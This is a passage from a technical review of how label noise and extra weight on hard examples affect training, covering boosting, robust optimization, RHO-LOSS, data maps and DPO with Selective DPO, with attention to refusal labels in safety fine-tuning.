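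The same weight appears in boosting, an older family of methods that build a classifier as a weighted vote among simple rules and focus on the examples the current vote gets wrong. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) compares the weights that two of these methods use. LogitBoost uses 1/(1 + e^m), which never exceeds 1, where m is positive when the vote agrees with the label. AdaBoost uses e^(−m), which has no upper limit and gives an example with m = −3 about 400 times the weight of one with m = +3. DPO's built-in weighting is fairly mild compared with AdaBoost's.

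### Which labels a network learns first

A network can take time to learn wrong labels, even when they produce large gradients. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The networks' errors produced large gradients from the start, but the loss took longer to begin falling than with the true labels. The networks started to fit the random labels after several passes through the data and eventually reached 99% to 100% training accuracy, but they did no better than guessing on new images. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share randomized.

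*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. This makes sense because correct labels on similar prompts produce gradients that point in much the same direction and add up, while the gradients from random errors point in many directions and partly cancel.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks trained with 20% of their labels corrupted still predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. With 80% corrupted, the figure was still 83%. Memorization of the wrong labels began only after 10 to 12 passes and was half complete after 18 to 23. By 200 passes, the networks had memorized at least 96% of them. Accuracy on new examples, measured against correct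 labels, peaked between the third and sixth passes, before memorization began, and then declined.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that a simple linear classifier also learns from the correct labels first and memorizes the wrong ones later. Their data form two clusters in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and some of the labels are random. At first all the examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labeled majority determines its direction. As the classifier improves, the contributions from correct labels shrink and those from wrong labels grow. Eventually the wrong labels dominate, and the many dimensions let the classifier memorize each of them separately. The proof uses ordinary cross-entropy. Difficulty weighting should shrink the contributions from correct labels sooner, so the period before memorization would probably be shorter.

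Language models can also learn the correct pattern before they memorize wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong sums in 5% of the training examples. By step 4,000, the main model gave the first digit of the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabeled problems, though it had never seen those sums. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Tänzer and colleagues identified phases of fitting, settling and memorization when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize names in text. It also cites Kim and colleagues' finding that, at noise rates of 20% to 60%, methods that train only a small share of a model's parameters generally resist label noise better than full fine-tuning.

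*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a partial exception, in which networks learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. Liu and Lu computed each update from the whole dataset, which they argue gives each example in the small mislabeled group a larger share of the progress. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because successive batches contain different errors. The task may matter too, because networks often memorize sums of this kind long before they learn the rule, and until then a wrong label contradicts no general pattern they have learned.

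Liu and Lu report a similar result for images of handwritten digits, but the numbers are weak evidence. After one pass through training data with 5% of labels corrupted, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that misread 97% of the images would match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance if those labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits. After a second pass, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

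Networks memorize wrong labels through repeated exposure, and preference training often makes a single pass through the data, as it did in the *FocalPO* experiments. Safety fine-tuning may therefore stop before much memorization happens. But the number of passes in these experiments is a poor guide to how soon a large pretrained model will memorize errors. Liu and Lu found that bigger networks fit their training labels faster, and a method that samples hard examples more often can show the model a wrong label many times in one nominal pass.

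### When large gradients become overfitting

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes good generalization as a small gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. A model overfits when it fits the recorded labels well but does much worse on new examples. For safety labels, overfitting is harmful when fitting particular wrong labels makes the model refuse or comply wrongly on other prompts.

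A large gradient on a wrong label doesn't prove that the model will learn the error and extend it to new prompts. Correct labels on similar prompts may have a stronger effect, or training may end before the model learns the error. Even if the model memorizes the error, its answers to other prompts may not change. Du and colleagues trained models on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. The models learned to reproduce those wrong answers almost perfectly, but they also solved new problems with nearly perfect accuracy. When the researchers read predictions from a middle layer on the mislabeled problems, about half matched the correct sum, which suggests that the model still computed the right answer and replaced it only near the end of the network. Those errors were rare and random, though. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse at high enough noise rates, and errors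 caused by a prompt's content would be easier for a model to extend to new prompts.

Difficulty weighting can also cause harm without any memorization. Take a group of harmless requests so similar that the model gives each the same probability q of an answer, and suppose a share e of them carry the label "refuse". Under plain cross-entropy, the pushes balance when

(1 − e)(1 − q) = e q

so q = 1 − e. With 6% wrong labels the model answers with probability 0.94. If the pushes also carry the fixed weight (1 − p)², they balance when

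q / (1 − q) = ((1 − e) / e)^(1/3)

and q falls to 0.71. The model still favors the right response, but if it samples from these probabilities it refuses 29% of the requests instead of 6%. A test that counted only its most likely response would miss the change entirely.

Contested labels cause a similar problem. If 40% of raters would refuse a request and each example records one rater's verdict, a model trained with plain cross-entropy learns a 60% chance of answering, which matches the raters. The fixed weight lowers that to 53%. Contested examples also stay hard unless the model memorizes them one by one, so they keep getting extra weight after the weight on clear cases has shrunk.

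Testing for overfitting requires comparing how models trained with and without difficulty weighting perform on new prompts with carefully checked labels. If the same raters label the new prompts, a model that copies their shared mistakes will do well on both the training and test labels, so the gap between its two scores will be small even though its refusals are still wrong. For contested labels, a test can only compare the model with the spread of raters' views.

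### A theorem about random errors

The calculation with similar requests suggests that a minority of random errors makes a model less confident but doesn't change its preferred response. This doesn't always hold when one set of parameters must fit different kinds of examples.

The choice of loss matters here. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives the same accuracy, measured on correct labels, as training on clean ones. Simply minimizing the number of mistakes has this property when every label flips with the same probability e, below one half. A classifier's error rate on the noisy labels is then

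e + (1 − 2e) × (its error rate on correct labels)

so the best classifier remains the best. But finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, and practical methods minimize a smoother loss that charges more for confident mistakes. With such a loss, a classifier that is confidently right can look worse on noisy data than one that is often wrong. Manwani and Sastry found that squared error tolerates uniform noise for linear classifiers, but that other common losses do not.

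Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosters that combine simple rules in a linear vote and minimize a convex loss. The loss must fall smoothly toward zero as the vote agrees more strongly with the label. Because the loss is convex, the booster never gives an example less weight as the vote moves further against its label. They proved that for any such loss and any rate of random label flips between zero and one half, there is a dataset that some linear vote classifies perfectly but on which the booster, trained with the flips, gets half the examples wrong. Stopping after a chosen number of rounds doesn't prevent this. Setting a limit in advance on the total size of the voting weights doesn't prevent it either, though the error is then only arbitrarily close to one half.

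The dataset has just four examples, all with the true label +1. Each has two scores, one from each of two simple rules, and c is a small positive number:

- one example at (1, 0);
- two identical examples at (c, −c);
- one example at (c, 5c).

The first rule alone classifies all four examples correctly. But the example at (1, 0) gets such a strong vote that its flipped copies add a large loss, which leads the booster to give that rule less weight. The other three examples have weak votes, and the booster can strengthen them overall with the least added loss by relying on the second rule, because the example at (c, 5c) gains more than the two at (c, −c) lose. The booster relies on the second rule so heavily that it misclassifies both examples at (c, −c), even though the large loss came from flipped copies of the example at (1, 0).

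Plain cross-entropy meets the theorem's conditions, so a linear classifier can fail in this way without added difficulty weighting. The fixed weight (1 − p)² meets them too, because its push, (1 − p)³, also grows as p falls. The focal loss with g = 2 narrowly fails to meet them, because its push peaks near p = 0.06 and then declines slightly as p falls further. However, the theorem describes a worst case. Long and Servedio choose c to suit the loss and the noise rate, so the result doesn't show that typical datasets cause such failures. They leave open whether boosters can tolerate lower noise rates that depend on c, and they note that some boosters outside this class tolerate random noise.

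The failure depends on the restriction to linear votes. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) used a boosting method of the same general kind to build other models, including decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, these models learned the best possible predictor at any noise rate below one half. Mansour et al. conclude that the linear model causes this particular failure, rather than the convex loss or the boosting procedure. A more flexible model can lower its confidence on the examples at (1, 0) without changing its predictions for the others.

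Large neural networks have that flexibility, so the theorem does not imply that a few random errors will ruin a language model's refusals. It applies more directly to linear safety classifiers, such as those developers train on a language model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. The same flexibility also lets the language model memorize individual wrong labels if training continues long enough.

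## What happened when classifiers with noisy labels were trained on their hardest examples?

Researchers have usually tested this by changing a known share of a dataset's labels and comparing training methods on a test set with correct labels. Classifiers usually lost accuracy, sometimes almost all of it, when training concentrated heavily on the hardest examples. Milder emphasis did much less harm, and in a few experiments it helped.

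### Boosting

The oldest of these tests concern boosting and are now mostly of historical interest. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) compared four boosting algorithms. AdaBoost and LogitBoost never lower an example's weight as the combined vote moves further against its label, but BrownBoost and RobustBoost do once the vote is so far against the label that the remaining rounds are unlikely to reverse it.

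The main test used synthetic data modeled on Long and Servedio's proof. Each example has 21 features, each either +1 or −1. The majority value always matches the correct label, but in three quarters of the examples the majority is only 11 to 10. All four boosters learned this rule perfectly from 1,600 correctly labeled examples. The table shows their error rates on new, correctly labeled examples after the researchers randomly flipped some of the training labels.

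| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

LogitBoost, which limits how much weight an example can have, did no better than AdaBoost. On these data, capping the weight of a wrong label was not enough, and the weight had to come back down. These error rates don't apply to DPO, which uses LogitBoost's weighting on a far more flexible model. They also depend on how close the votes are. When the researchers widened the majorities, AdaBoost's error with 10% of labels flipped fell to 2% and LogitBoost's fell to zero.

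BrownBoost and RobustBoost need an estimate of how many examples to abandon, and they make many errors when it is too low. When the estimate was two percentage points below the true noise rate, both misclassified 28% to 40% of the training examples, measured against the correct labels. When it was two points above, the error was zero in five of six cases and 14% in the other. For the results in the table, the researchers started the estimate at zero and raised it whenever training stalled.

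The differences were much smaller on real data. On a set of satellite images with 1,126 training examples and 20% of labels flipped, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.946 for AdaBoost, 0.942 for LogitBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With four times as many examples and no flipped labels, AdaBoost and LogitBoost were slightly ahead, so abandoning hard examples slightly hurts performance when their labels are right.

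### Training for the worst-off examples

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the part of the data on which it does worst. It aims to protect small groups, such as comments that mention a particular religion, on which a model can fail while its average accuracy stays high. Often nobody has recorded which examples belong to which group. But if every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, a developer can minimize the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. That average is an upper bound on every group's average loss, so reducing it tightens the bound. This version is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Another version, χ²-DRO, weights each example by how far its loss exceeds a threshold.

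Mislabeled examples can come to make up most of the worst fraction, as they can with any set selected for high loss. Training lowers the loss on the correctly labeled examples in it, so other correctly labeled examples replace them, while the mislabeled ones stay until the model memorizes them.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Both versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their test accuracy fluctuated even as their loss fell steadily. The researchers then repeatedly trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. This alone is weak evidence that noisy labels had caused the problem, because deleting the hardest fifth of a dataset makes it easier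 for any method. But when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both versions of DRO lost accuracy and became unstable again.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, drops a small share ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 100 with ε at 5% and α at 10%, the CVaR version ignores the five worst examples and trains on roughly the next ten. The theoretical guarantee requires ε to be at least the true share of outliers, but a large ε also discards rare examples with correct labels. On CelebA, where the model had to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst-off group rose and then fell as ε increased, and the best value was 0.5%. The smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the photographs, so it was hard to remove bad labels without also removing members of that group.

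Zhai and colleagues also ran a test with the toxicity labels from Civil Comments, without flipping any. They fine-tuned BERT on 269,038 comments and measured accuracy overall and on the worst of 16 groups.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 90.1% | 67.2% |

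Training with CVaR lowered overall accuracy by three points and did not improve accuracy for the worst group, which it was meant to help. DORO, which sets aside the highest losses, appears to have fixed this, but the evidence is weak. With five runs per method, the 95% confidence intervals for the worst group overlap (63.9 ± 4.4 for CVaR and 68.0 ± 2.1 for DORO). The researchers also used group labels to choose the best model from each run, which a developer without such labels could not do. The test labels come from the same collection in which Zhu, Wang and colleagues' raters often rejected the labels, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

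### Subtracting the loss of a held-out model

DORO uses only the size of the loss, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model finds equally hard. RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss selection, adds a second measurement. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet*, first train a separate model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example. During the main training run, each example's score is

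score = current model's loss − held-out model's loss

At each step they typically draw 320 examples at random and train on the 32 with the highest scores.

Suppose a harmless question about ibuprofen has the wrong label "refuse". The current model and the held-out model have both learned from similar questions and give that label a probability of 0.1, so both losses are 2.3 and the score, which is the difference between them, is zero. A disguised request for a poison has the correct label "refuse". The current model gives that label a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.2, but the held-out model was trained on similar disguises and gives it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. The score is 1.1. A bread recipe that both models handle well scores about zero. Selection by loss alone would choose the ibuprofen question first, while RHO-LOSS would choose the disguised request.

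The table shows the final accuracy of image classifiers trained on a tenth of each large batch, selected in one of four ways. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has more classes, and CINIC-10 resembles CIFAR-10 but has more images. Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photographs from the web, with their original label errors.

| Training data | Random | Highest loss | Lowest held-out loss | RHO-LOSS |
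|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% randomized | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 60% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% randomized | 78% | 16% | 64% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

With 10% of the labels randomized, high-loss selection lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90% to 28%. The drop was so large partly because the method selected 32 of every 320 examples, and about 32 of those 320 had wrong labels. Once a model had learned the classes, wrong labels could fill the entire batch. Selecting the hardest half would have mixed them with many correct labels. In an earlier workshop version, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) counted the selected examples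 and found that those with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the mislabeled ones.

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because high-loss selection reached only 36% accuracy on CINIC-10 before the researchers added any noise. Mindermann and colleagues point to outliers, examples with unusual features that seldom appear in the test set. In one experiment they made 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 rare. High-loss selection chose more examples from the rare classes than random selection did, and RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer. Choosing fewer rare examples improves average accuracy, but a safety developer may want the model to learn from rare kinds of harmful request.

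Avoiding wrong labels was not enough either. The researchers tried selecting the examples that the held-out model predicted best (the "lowest held-out loss" column), which removes nearly all the randomized labels. This method did no better than random selection in the workshop version and much worse in the later experiments. It can't skip examples that the current model has already learned, so most of the training is wasted.

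The researchers also tried a method that samples examples with large gradients more often but reduces their weight in proportion, so that each example keeps its ordinary influence on average. On the three noisy datasets it reached 84%, 48% and 79%, about the same as random selection. The harm in the table therefore seems to come from giving hard examples extra influence rather than from sampling them more often.

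Mindermann and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise closer to real rating errors, both on handwritten digits. In the first test, they chose four classes that a trained model often confuses and changed each label in them with probability one half, so about half of the 2s became 5s. In the second, they trained on 60,000 generated digits that each have more than one plausible reading, much like examples with contested labels. High-loss selection did worse with both kinds of noise than on ordinary digits, while RHO-LOSS still performed well.

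That result depends on the held-out labels. Suppose 70% of the held-out questions about doses are wrongly labeled "refuse". The held-out model would then have a loss of 0.36 on "refuse" and 1.2 on "answer". If the current model gives both labels equal probability, its loss is 0.69 on either one, so a wrong "refuse" scores +0.33 and a correct "answer" scores −0.51. RHO-LOSS would rank the wrong labels higher because the held-out model has learned to predict them from other data.

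### Always wrong and undecided

An example's loss at a single point in training doesn't show whether the model consistently disagrees with the label or keeps changing its prediction. Suppose the model gives the labels of two examples a probability of 0.1 after the first pass through the data. Over four passes, the first example stays at 0.1, while the second goes from 0.1 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. High-loss selection treats them alike after the first pass. The data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues separate them by the mean of these probabilities (confidence) and their standard deviation (variability). The first example has a confidence of 0.1 and a variability of 0 because the model disagrees with its label on every pass. The second has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.35 because the model's prediction keeps changing.

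To test whether a model always getting an example wrong indicates a bad label, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of about 40,000 sentences in which a model must choose the word that fills a blank. They flipped labels only on examples the model had found easy. After retraining, the model had low confidence on the flipped examples. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test, while one using only variability scored about 70%.

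They then applied the confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. So about a quarter to a third of the flagged labels were correct, and the model had failed to learn those examples.

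The researchers also trained new models on a third of each dataset and tested them on shifted data (test sets that other people had built separately or designed to fool models). The table shows accuracy on those tests. MultiNLI uses the same task as SNLI but covers more kinds of text, and in QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Training data | All examples | Random third | Lowest-confidence third | Highest-variability third |
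|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the undecided examples gave the best results on every dataset. Training on the third with the lowest confidence, where bad labels are concentrated, also beat training on the full dataset each time. The relabeled sample suggests that roughly 6% of SNLI's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Even if all of them fell in the lowest-confidence third, about four fifths of that third would still have sound labels.

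Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the SNLI experiment with a much smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, and got far worse results from the hardest examples. Training on the hardest third gave 58.6% accuracy on SNLI's own test set, compared with 87.9% for a random third and 88.9% for the most undecided third. Swayamdipta and colleagues had reached 91.8% on that test set with the lowest-confidence third. The follow-up is a small student project, and Bishnu and Gondoputro only suspect that wrong labels caused the drop. Still, undecided examples worked well in both studies, unlike the hardest ones.

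Training only on undecided examples can also fail. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on just the 17% of WinoGrande examples with the most variable predictions, or on a smaller share, it did no better than guessing. Training worked once they replaced a tenth of that 17% with easy examples.

The two patterns also don't correspond to wrong and contested labels. SNLI's development set records several annotators' votes, and the researchers found that annotators often disagreed about examples on which the model had low confidence. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence provided. A contested label is therefore likely to look "always wrong", just as a wrong one does. And if training continues long enough for the model to memorize a wrong label, the probability it assigns to that label rises from low to high, which increases variability and makes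 the label look undecided.

### When extra weight on hard examples helped

The most recent of these tests supports emphasizing hard examples. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train several networks and use their disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. Each network learns from a different share of every batch, taking the examples with the highest loss first. With five networks, the shares are evenly spaced from half the batch to all of it. The researchers added random label noise to 10% and then 20% of CIFAR-10 and compared this ensemble with an ordinary one and with one that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples.

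With 20% noise, the high-loss ensemble scored 88.9 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ordinary ensemble scored 83.7 and the randomly weighted one 83.8. This is a real advantage, but not in classification. Training the networks on different shares of the data is meant to make their disagreement more informative, which it may do even if the networks haven't learned the right labels.

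Accuracy is more relevant to refusals, and the high-loss ensemble's advantage in accuracy shrank as noise increased. Its networks were on average 1.1 points more accurate than those in an ordinary ensemble without added noise, 0.7 points with 10% noise, and 0.3 points with 20% noise (84.7% against 84.4%). At 20% noise, the network trained on only the hardest half was the most accurate of the five, at 85.4%. The one trained on whole batches, which is effectively ordinary training, reached 83.8%. That is about half a point below the ordinary ensemble's average, so differences of that size may not mean much.

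Wang and colleagues argue that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while examples from underrepresented groups have consistently high ones, so wrong labels are unlikely to dominate the selection pass after pass. The other experiments suggest otherwise. The workshop version of RHO-LOSS found that wrong labels did dominate high-loss selection, and in Swayamdipta and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence in most of the flipped labels was steadily low. Wang and colleagues' detection scores and accuracies can't show whether wrong labels dominated their selection, because neither measures which examples the training selected.

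The strength of the selection offers a simpler explanation. A batch of 128 with 20% noise contains about 26 wrong labels. Even if all of them are among the hardest 64 examples, the other 38 labels are correct, and the wrong ones are spread over nine other classes. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, a batch could consist entirely of wrong labels.

The argument about erratic losses would also fail for systematic errors. If raters marked a fifth of harmless questions about doses "refuse" because of the same alarming words, those labels would have consistently high losses, like those of an underrepresented group. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, high-loss selection would keep choosing them, at least until the model learned the mistake. With only two labels, the errors would also all push the model toward refusing instead of being spread over nine classes.

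Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report a much larger benefit. Their method, RGD, gives each example the weight

weight = e^(min(loss, τ) / (τ + 1))

where τ caps the loss that counts. With τ = 1 the hardest example has at most 1.65 times the weight of one with zero loss, and no value of τ can raise that ratio above 2.72. After the researchers flipped 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, ordinary training reached 76.8% and RGD 90.7%. With 40% flipped, the figures were 70.8% and 88.9%. TERM, an earlier method without the cap, averaged 58.7% at 20% noise with a standard deviation of 40 points, so some of its runs probably collapsed.

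The comparison with TERM supports using the cap. The gain over ordinary training is harder to explain, because RGD still gives a wrong label at least as much weight as an easy correct one. The gain may come from something other than the relative weights, such as the larger steps that result when every weight is at least 1. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) found that focal loss helped on shifted test data and slightly hurt on ordinary data, but this evidence is less useful here because the experiments added no noise.

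### Which of these settings resembles a safety dataset?

Civil Comments is the closest in subject to safety data, because its labels are human judgments about harmful text and nobody added artificial errors. CVaR's emphasis on hard examples modestly hurt performance there and had no clear benefit. The test also trained a pretrained language model for only five passes through the data, which is closer to safety fine-tuning than training an image classifier from scratch for a hundred passes or more. But the model classified comments rather than writing responses, so the test can't show whether a wrong label would change how a model refuses.

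Of these experiments, the ones on digits have errors most like those in safety labels. Relabeling half of the 2s as 5s crudely imitates a rater's confusion between two similar kinds of request, and the ambiguous digits resemble prompts that a policy doesn't settle. Both cases suggest that selecting high-loss examples can do harm when label errors depend on content. But digits are so easy to classify that we can infer little about language from the size of the effect.

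Testing for over-refusal requires label errors that run mostly one way, with harmless prompts marked "refuse" more often than harmful ones are marked "answer". Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran a similar test on face images, flipping labels only on images without faces. With 20% of those labels flipped, all four boosters scored above 0.998 on the area under the ROC curve. But that measure depends only on how a classifier ranks examples, so a classifier that reported faces far too often could still score perfectly if it ranked images with faces above those without. The equivalent problem in a safety model would be over-refusal, which this measure would not detect.

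Most of the other tests used labels flipped at random, which stand out because nearly all similar examples are labeled correctly. In safety data, many errors repeat across similar examples, so these tests probably overstate both how strongly difficulty weighting favors wrong labels and how well the remedies work. For example, if raters mislabeled most of a group of similar prompts, DORO would set aside the few correct labels first.

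## Does preference training suffer from hard pairs, and are those pairs mislabeled?

In most of the classifier experiments, researchers added the wrong labels themselves and knew where they were. Studies of preference training mostly use existing datasets in which nobody has checked most of the labels. Several of these studies found that DPO produces a better general assistant when hard pairs have less influence. The most detailed study attributes this to the limits of the model rather than to wrong labels, but its main test would have missed wrong labels even if a large minority of the labels were wrong.

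### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, questioned whether every correctly labeled pair helps. They first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder than others. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model's margin stayed above 0.4. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned these pairs in much the same order.

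Tracking every pair at every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used loss as a substitute. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. The average had a correlation of about 0.93 with how late a model learned the pair. As with any measure based on loss, mislabeled pairs could look easy if raters repeated the same mistake across many similar pairs.

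Gao and colleagues then trained four models (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two datasets, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and a cleaner mix from the company Argilla (about 7,000). They compared training on all pairs in random order, all pairs from easiest to hardest, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Every run used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO, so the comparison did not favor the easy pairs. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 general instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's.

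On both datasets, all four models did better without the hard pairs. Including them lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4%. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. The researchers also tried other learning rates, and they mixed random pairs into every batch in case the sudden change from easy to hard was the problem. Neither prevented the decline.

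The proposed method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of the data in order of difficulty. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
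| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The 9.4% figure is a fairer estimate than the apparently large gains over DPO because it comes from comparing models trained with the same settings. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from another paper instead of training those models themselves.

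Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got mixed results from Selective DPO when they compared it with their own method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. With Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Longer answers may explain most of that gain, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce them. With Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates rose slightly. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO scored only 3.3% on the length-controlled measure, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A score that low probably reflects a failed training run rather than the loss of the hard pairs.

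### Are the hardest pairs mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly correct but exceed the model's capacity. They tested for label errors by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and training Mistral-7B again. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs.

This test can detect label errors only if they are very common. Suppose 20% of the 2,800 hardest pairs (40% of the 7,000 total) have wrong labels. Reversing all 2,800 corrects 560 labels and makes the other 2,240 wrong, so the group ends up with four times as many wrong labels. Reversal reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the group is wrong, which would mean more than a fifth of the whole dataset. The result makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs had reversed labels, but a large minority could have been wrong and could have caused much of the harm.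 The test also can't detect contested labels, since reversing a pair on which careful raters are evenly split leaves it just as contested.

Gao and colleagues ran this test only on the cleaner dataset. They link the greater damage from hard pairs on UltraFeedback to the mislabeled pairs that other researchers had already found there. This evidence is only suggestive, because the hard half of UltraFeedback also has about ten times as many pairs as the hard part of the Argilla data, so it changes the model over many more steps.

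The attempt to correct labels is better evidence against label error. It used a separate reward model, a model trained to score responses, to find mislabeled pairs in UltraFeedback, and reversed only those. Win rates rose by less than one percentage point. If wrong labels caused most of the harm and the reward model found most of them, the gain should have been larger. But a reward model can share the biases of whoever labeled the data, and it will also reverse some correct labels. Label smoothing is less informative because it treated every label as having a 40% chance of being wrong, which weakened the training signal from easy pairs as well as hard ones.

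Gao and colleagues also printed nine of the Argilla pairs, which suggest a mixture of causes. In the three easiest, the rejected response is babyish chatter full of giggles and bounces. In two of the three hardest, the chatty response is the preferred one. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text, with "yes" among the options. A breathless speech about passports is labeled as better than the answer "Yes." The model had presumably learned from many other pairs that such chatter is rejected, so its loss was high when the chatter was labeled as preferred. The researchers describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled".

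The three pairs from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline, have correct labels. One requires adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one, and another requires translating Japanese into Filipino. A 7-billion-parameter model may well be unable to tell good answers from bad ones on such tasks. Nine pairs are too few to estimate how common mislabeled pairs and overly difficult pairs are, but in this sample the wrong labels are among the hardest pairs, at higher difficulty than the pairs that are correctly labeled but too difficult.

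The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from a comparison of three sizes of Qwen-2.5. As Gao and colleagues added pairs from easiest to hardest, performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. If the hard pairs were all mislabeled, a larger model should not benefit from training on more of them. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a pair's value depends on the model and training method as well as the data.

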